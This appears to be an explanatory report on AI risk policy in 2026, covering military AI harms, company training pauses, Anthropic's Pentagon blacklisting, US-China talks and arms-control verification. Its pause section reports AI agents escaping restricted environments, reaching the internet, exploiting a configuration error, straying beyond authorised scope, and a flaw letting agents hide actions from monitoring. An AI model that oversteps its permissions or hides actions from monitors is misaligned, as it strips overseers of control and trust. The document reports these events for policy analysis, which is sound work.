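In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants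 worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, while critics are often concerned with institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential government agendas can obscure documented harms. A ministry with ten AI specialists has to choose what they work on. Researchers could test whether extinction warnings divert institutions from other harms by comparing grants, hearings and staff posts before and after the warnings of May 2023.

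Military AI is hard to place in the debate over whether to prioritize AI's present harms or its existential risk. Lists of present harms typically cover jobs, bias and surveillance, but not harm to civilians in war, such as the children in Minab. Some precautions would help with both concerns, such as recording what a system recommended and giving officers enough time to check it. The two compete when a government must choose between funding research on superintelligence and restoring its civilian-protection staff.

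### What the evidence covers

The seven components of human security show how uneven the evidence is:

| Component | Evidence on military AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Deaths in Minab and Gaza in campaigns that used AI | Strong on the deaths, weak on AI's share of them |
| Community | Officers' accounts of Lavender rating a whole population | Moderate, from unnamed sources |
| Political | Surveillance that helps rulers suppress dissent, and the theory of automated coups | Moderate on surveillance, theoretical on coups |
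| Health | Attacks that damage hospitals, power and water | Thin, because nobody has separated out AI's part |
| Economic | Lost homes, wages and workplaces in wars that used AI | Thin for the same reason |
| Food | Possible effects of attacks on farms, ports and roads | Almost none |
| Environmental | Possible pollution from a larger number of attacks | Almost none |

The evidence is best where harm is sudden and visible, as when a missile hits a school and leaves wreckage that can be photographed and victims who can be named. If AI helps an army find and destroy more power stations, people may die months later from dirty water or untreated illness, and investigators are unlikely to trace those deaths to a targeting program. Kempkey and colleagues' study does not fill this gap, because it takes the direct harm of regional wars for granted and examines only how those wars might lead to something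 worse.

Armed forces could provide much of the missing evidence. For each attack that harmed civilians, they could record whether software had proposed the target, how old the software's data were and how long a person had spent checking the data. If they kept the same records for attacks that harmed no civilians, researchers could compare the two groups.

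## The record of attempts to slow AI development or limit its military use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their most advanced work, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for restricting military uses of its model, and governments promised several times to keep people in charge of weapons. The pauses in training lasted weeks, and none of the promises included inspections. These events are still the most direct evidence on whether anyone can halt AI development, because they show what companies and states did when their rivals were free to continue.

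### Pauses by AI companies

In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had halted some of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the halt applied to models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace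 safety work.

All the interruptions that year were partial:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
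| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |

The 28 August date is from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the last row is from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

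OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that before restarting training, it fixed the flaws the agents had used. Separately, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired its production safeguards, but they had not verified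 this.

These pauses contradict a strict reading of the race argument, in which no developer slows down unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped without any agreement, and the new security work caused it significant costs and delays. But it had selfish reasons to stop, since an escaped agent can damage its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Eleven days is also a small part of a lead measured in months. The pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for years to prevent a danger that falls mostly on other people.

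Outsiders would also have struggled to check compliance. OpenAI disclosed its restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, would have paused about three weeks longer than OpenAI.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules may last longer than its pauses. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The whole process should take about an hour, compared with the week OpenAI took to identify its agents in July. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. But the hour starts only when the monitoring system detects a concern, so an agent that could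 hide its actions would avoid the rule.

Companies have added conditions to their promises to stop development. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

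Promises of this kind are weakest when a rival is close behind, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners. Companies can reasonably argue that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, but each company decides for itself whether it is the careful one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit how armed forces used its AI. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but that September the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

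Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The determination allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their military work.

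Anthropic went to court, and the result so far is split because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had acted to make a public example of the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The law behind the first designation concerns interference by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers manipulation of a system by "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

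The appeals judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the majority held that its motives did not matter. They accepted evidence, described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

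Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The court had not decided by 20 November, so Anthropic's exclusion from military work remained in force.

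That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms had ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader limits than Anthropic describes. The two sides may be referring to different versions of the terms. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his interview with CNBC, adds that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The war began two days after Anthropic's refusal. Claude reportedly identified points of interest for targeting in Iran. US commanders say people made the final decisions, so this role did not clearly fall under either of the two uses Anthropic had refused. A ban on fully autonomous weapons can therefore still allow AI-assisted targeting.

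The Pentagon also had other suppliers. According to an opinion piece in Savage Minds, the Pentagon has added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, and Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. One company's refusal can cause delay and expense, but it cannot stop armed forces from getting the same capability from a competitor willing to sell it.

Anthropic's refusal was expensive, but the company could afford it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates it lost billions of dollars in business, and that it raised 81.3 billion dollars when it went public in November. A smaller company that relied on military contracts might not have survived the same penalty.

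The ruling could also discourage developers from training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, because a buyer could see any built-in refusal as a risk to operations. Some researchers recommend such training as a protection against coups. But the court considered only whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable, not which limits on military AI would be wise.

### Agreements between companies and governments

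On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. An auditor might find that a company had broken its own rules, but the reported terms do not limit how powerful AI systems may become or how armed forces may use them.

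The United States and China have found it hard even to agree on what to discuss. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk" (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

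That November, Xi and President Biden nevertheless reached an understanding on nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, while TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* says that people must remain in control of the decision to fire. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow software to interpret radar signals and draft a list of targets as long as a person gave the final order.

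In May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a formal dialogue on AI, and in September they added a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that such a channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

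A working channel between Washington and Beijing might prevent a war, though it would not slow AI development. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital. Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Letting investigators from both countries examine the agent's logs would help more than a telephone call, though sharing them might reveal secrets about the AI system.

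Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions". He did not define "major" or say whether being involved means approving each attack or only switching the system on.

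The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, so for now the evidence for the understanding is mainly one official's recollection.

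At an economic summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, though he said its dangers needed careful management (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). A few days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. He was evidently willing to make some commitment on military use of AI, but not to limit how fast American companies develop it.

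### Promises about nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said "in some form" that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

These promises have a good chance of lasting because they require so little of leaders, few of whom would want to hand their most important decision to anyone, let alone to software. But even the Soviet Dead Hand system would arguably have been allowed under such a promise, because it left the final decision to officers, however little they knew.

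Foreign governments cannot check the promises either. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let an adversary inspect its launch software, and engineers could change the software after an inspection. A state might also exaggerate how automatic its forces are to make its threats more convincing.

### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

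The convention's review conference in November produced a weaker result. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on limits to weapons that kill without human control. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

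More states had voted for negotiations than belong to the convention, so lack of support was not the main obstacle. Decisions under the convention require consensus, which lets any member block an agreement, including the states with the most advanced weapons, which have the most to give up.

The outcome was still a small advance, because the experts who will draft the instrument may recommend making it legally binding, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles could probably stay in service under such rules.

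Willing states could instead negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons among themselves, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The mine treaty made mines less acceptable in much of the world, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage exports and smaller buyers without changing what the strongest armed forces build.

### What inspectors could check

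Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could measure what the treaties limited. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. An expert from either country could take the measurement and get the same answer. Even this kind of arms control is in decline, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

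Inspectors can count armed drones as they count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a person's approval before attacking. The same aircraft might require approval in peacetime and attack by itself after a software update. A Patriot battery needed only a different setting to fire automatically. Records of each attack could show whether a person had approved it, but the armed force that might have broken the rules would keep those records.

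AI models are even harder to control once they exist. Someone can copy a model onto ordinary storage devices and hide it in any building. Inspectors who obtained a copy could test its behaviour, but they could not prove that it would never do something dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as proof.

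Large training runs are easier to detect because they need specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ calculations and lasts 100 days. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at most, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to supply tens of thousands of homes.

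Inspectors could find such a site and count its chips. They would have more difficulty establishing what the chips were doing, because data centres that answer customers' questions use similar equipment. OpenAI could presumably have used idle chips for other work during its pauses, so its electricity use might not have fallen. A treaty would probably require monitoring equipment inside data centres, and each state would have to trust that the equipment was not being used to steal its secrets.

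### A draft treaty against superintelligence

One detailed proposal relies on chips being easier to monitor than software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold leading models passed years ago, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a registered, monitored site. People could keep using existing AI systems.

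The two limits fit together. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so reaching the banned level would take

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Anyone cheating would therefore have to combine many small sites or wait a very long time. However, the limits would become less effective as developers learned to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 10²⁴ calculations today would require about 4 × 10²² in three years. So the draft also bans research that would advance towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This ban is much harder to check because researchers can come up with ideas without using a data centre.

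A member of the treaty that suspected a violation could request an inspection. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, members would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions. They could then escalate to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Members could also use these measures against countries that had not joined. They would promise not to retaliate against measured action taken under the treaty.

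The draft resembles deterrence by sabotage, but it would give states agreed limits and a way to investigate before they attacked. Its biggest weakness is that a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. Within the coalition, the United States and China would have to accept that others might lawfully bomb their data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen support that assessment.

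### Whether limits would help rivals

Opponents of limits argue that a careful country would obey them while a rival cheated. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In war, a weapon that needs approval to act may lose to one that does not. Journalists and courts also make violations harder to hide in a democracy than in an authoritarian state, so the same treaty could constrain the democracy more. If Sullivan is right that China sees American proposals as traps, China has a similar worry.

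These arguments matter more for some limits than for others. A country whose submarines could retaliate days after a nuclear attack gains little from letting software decide to launch within minutes, so it could safely keep people in charge even if its rival did not. Limits on autonomous weapons could be a greater disadvantage in fast combat, though commanders also have reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, as the Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft showed. A country that stopped developing general AI would take the greatest risk if a rival secretly continued, so a halt would need much stronger verification than the other two limits.

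How much a country risks by being cautious also depends on the size of its lead. If the United States were six months ahead, a pause as long as OpenAI's in September would take up about 6 per cent of that lead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, since a country can be behind in chips and still make good models. But if the American lead in AI is as large as some officials claim, the United States could easily spend a few months on safety work and stay ahead.
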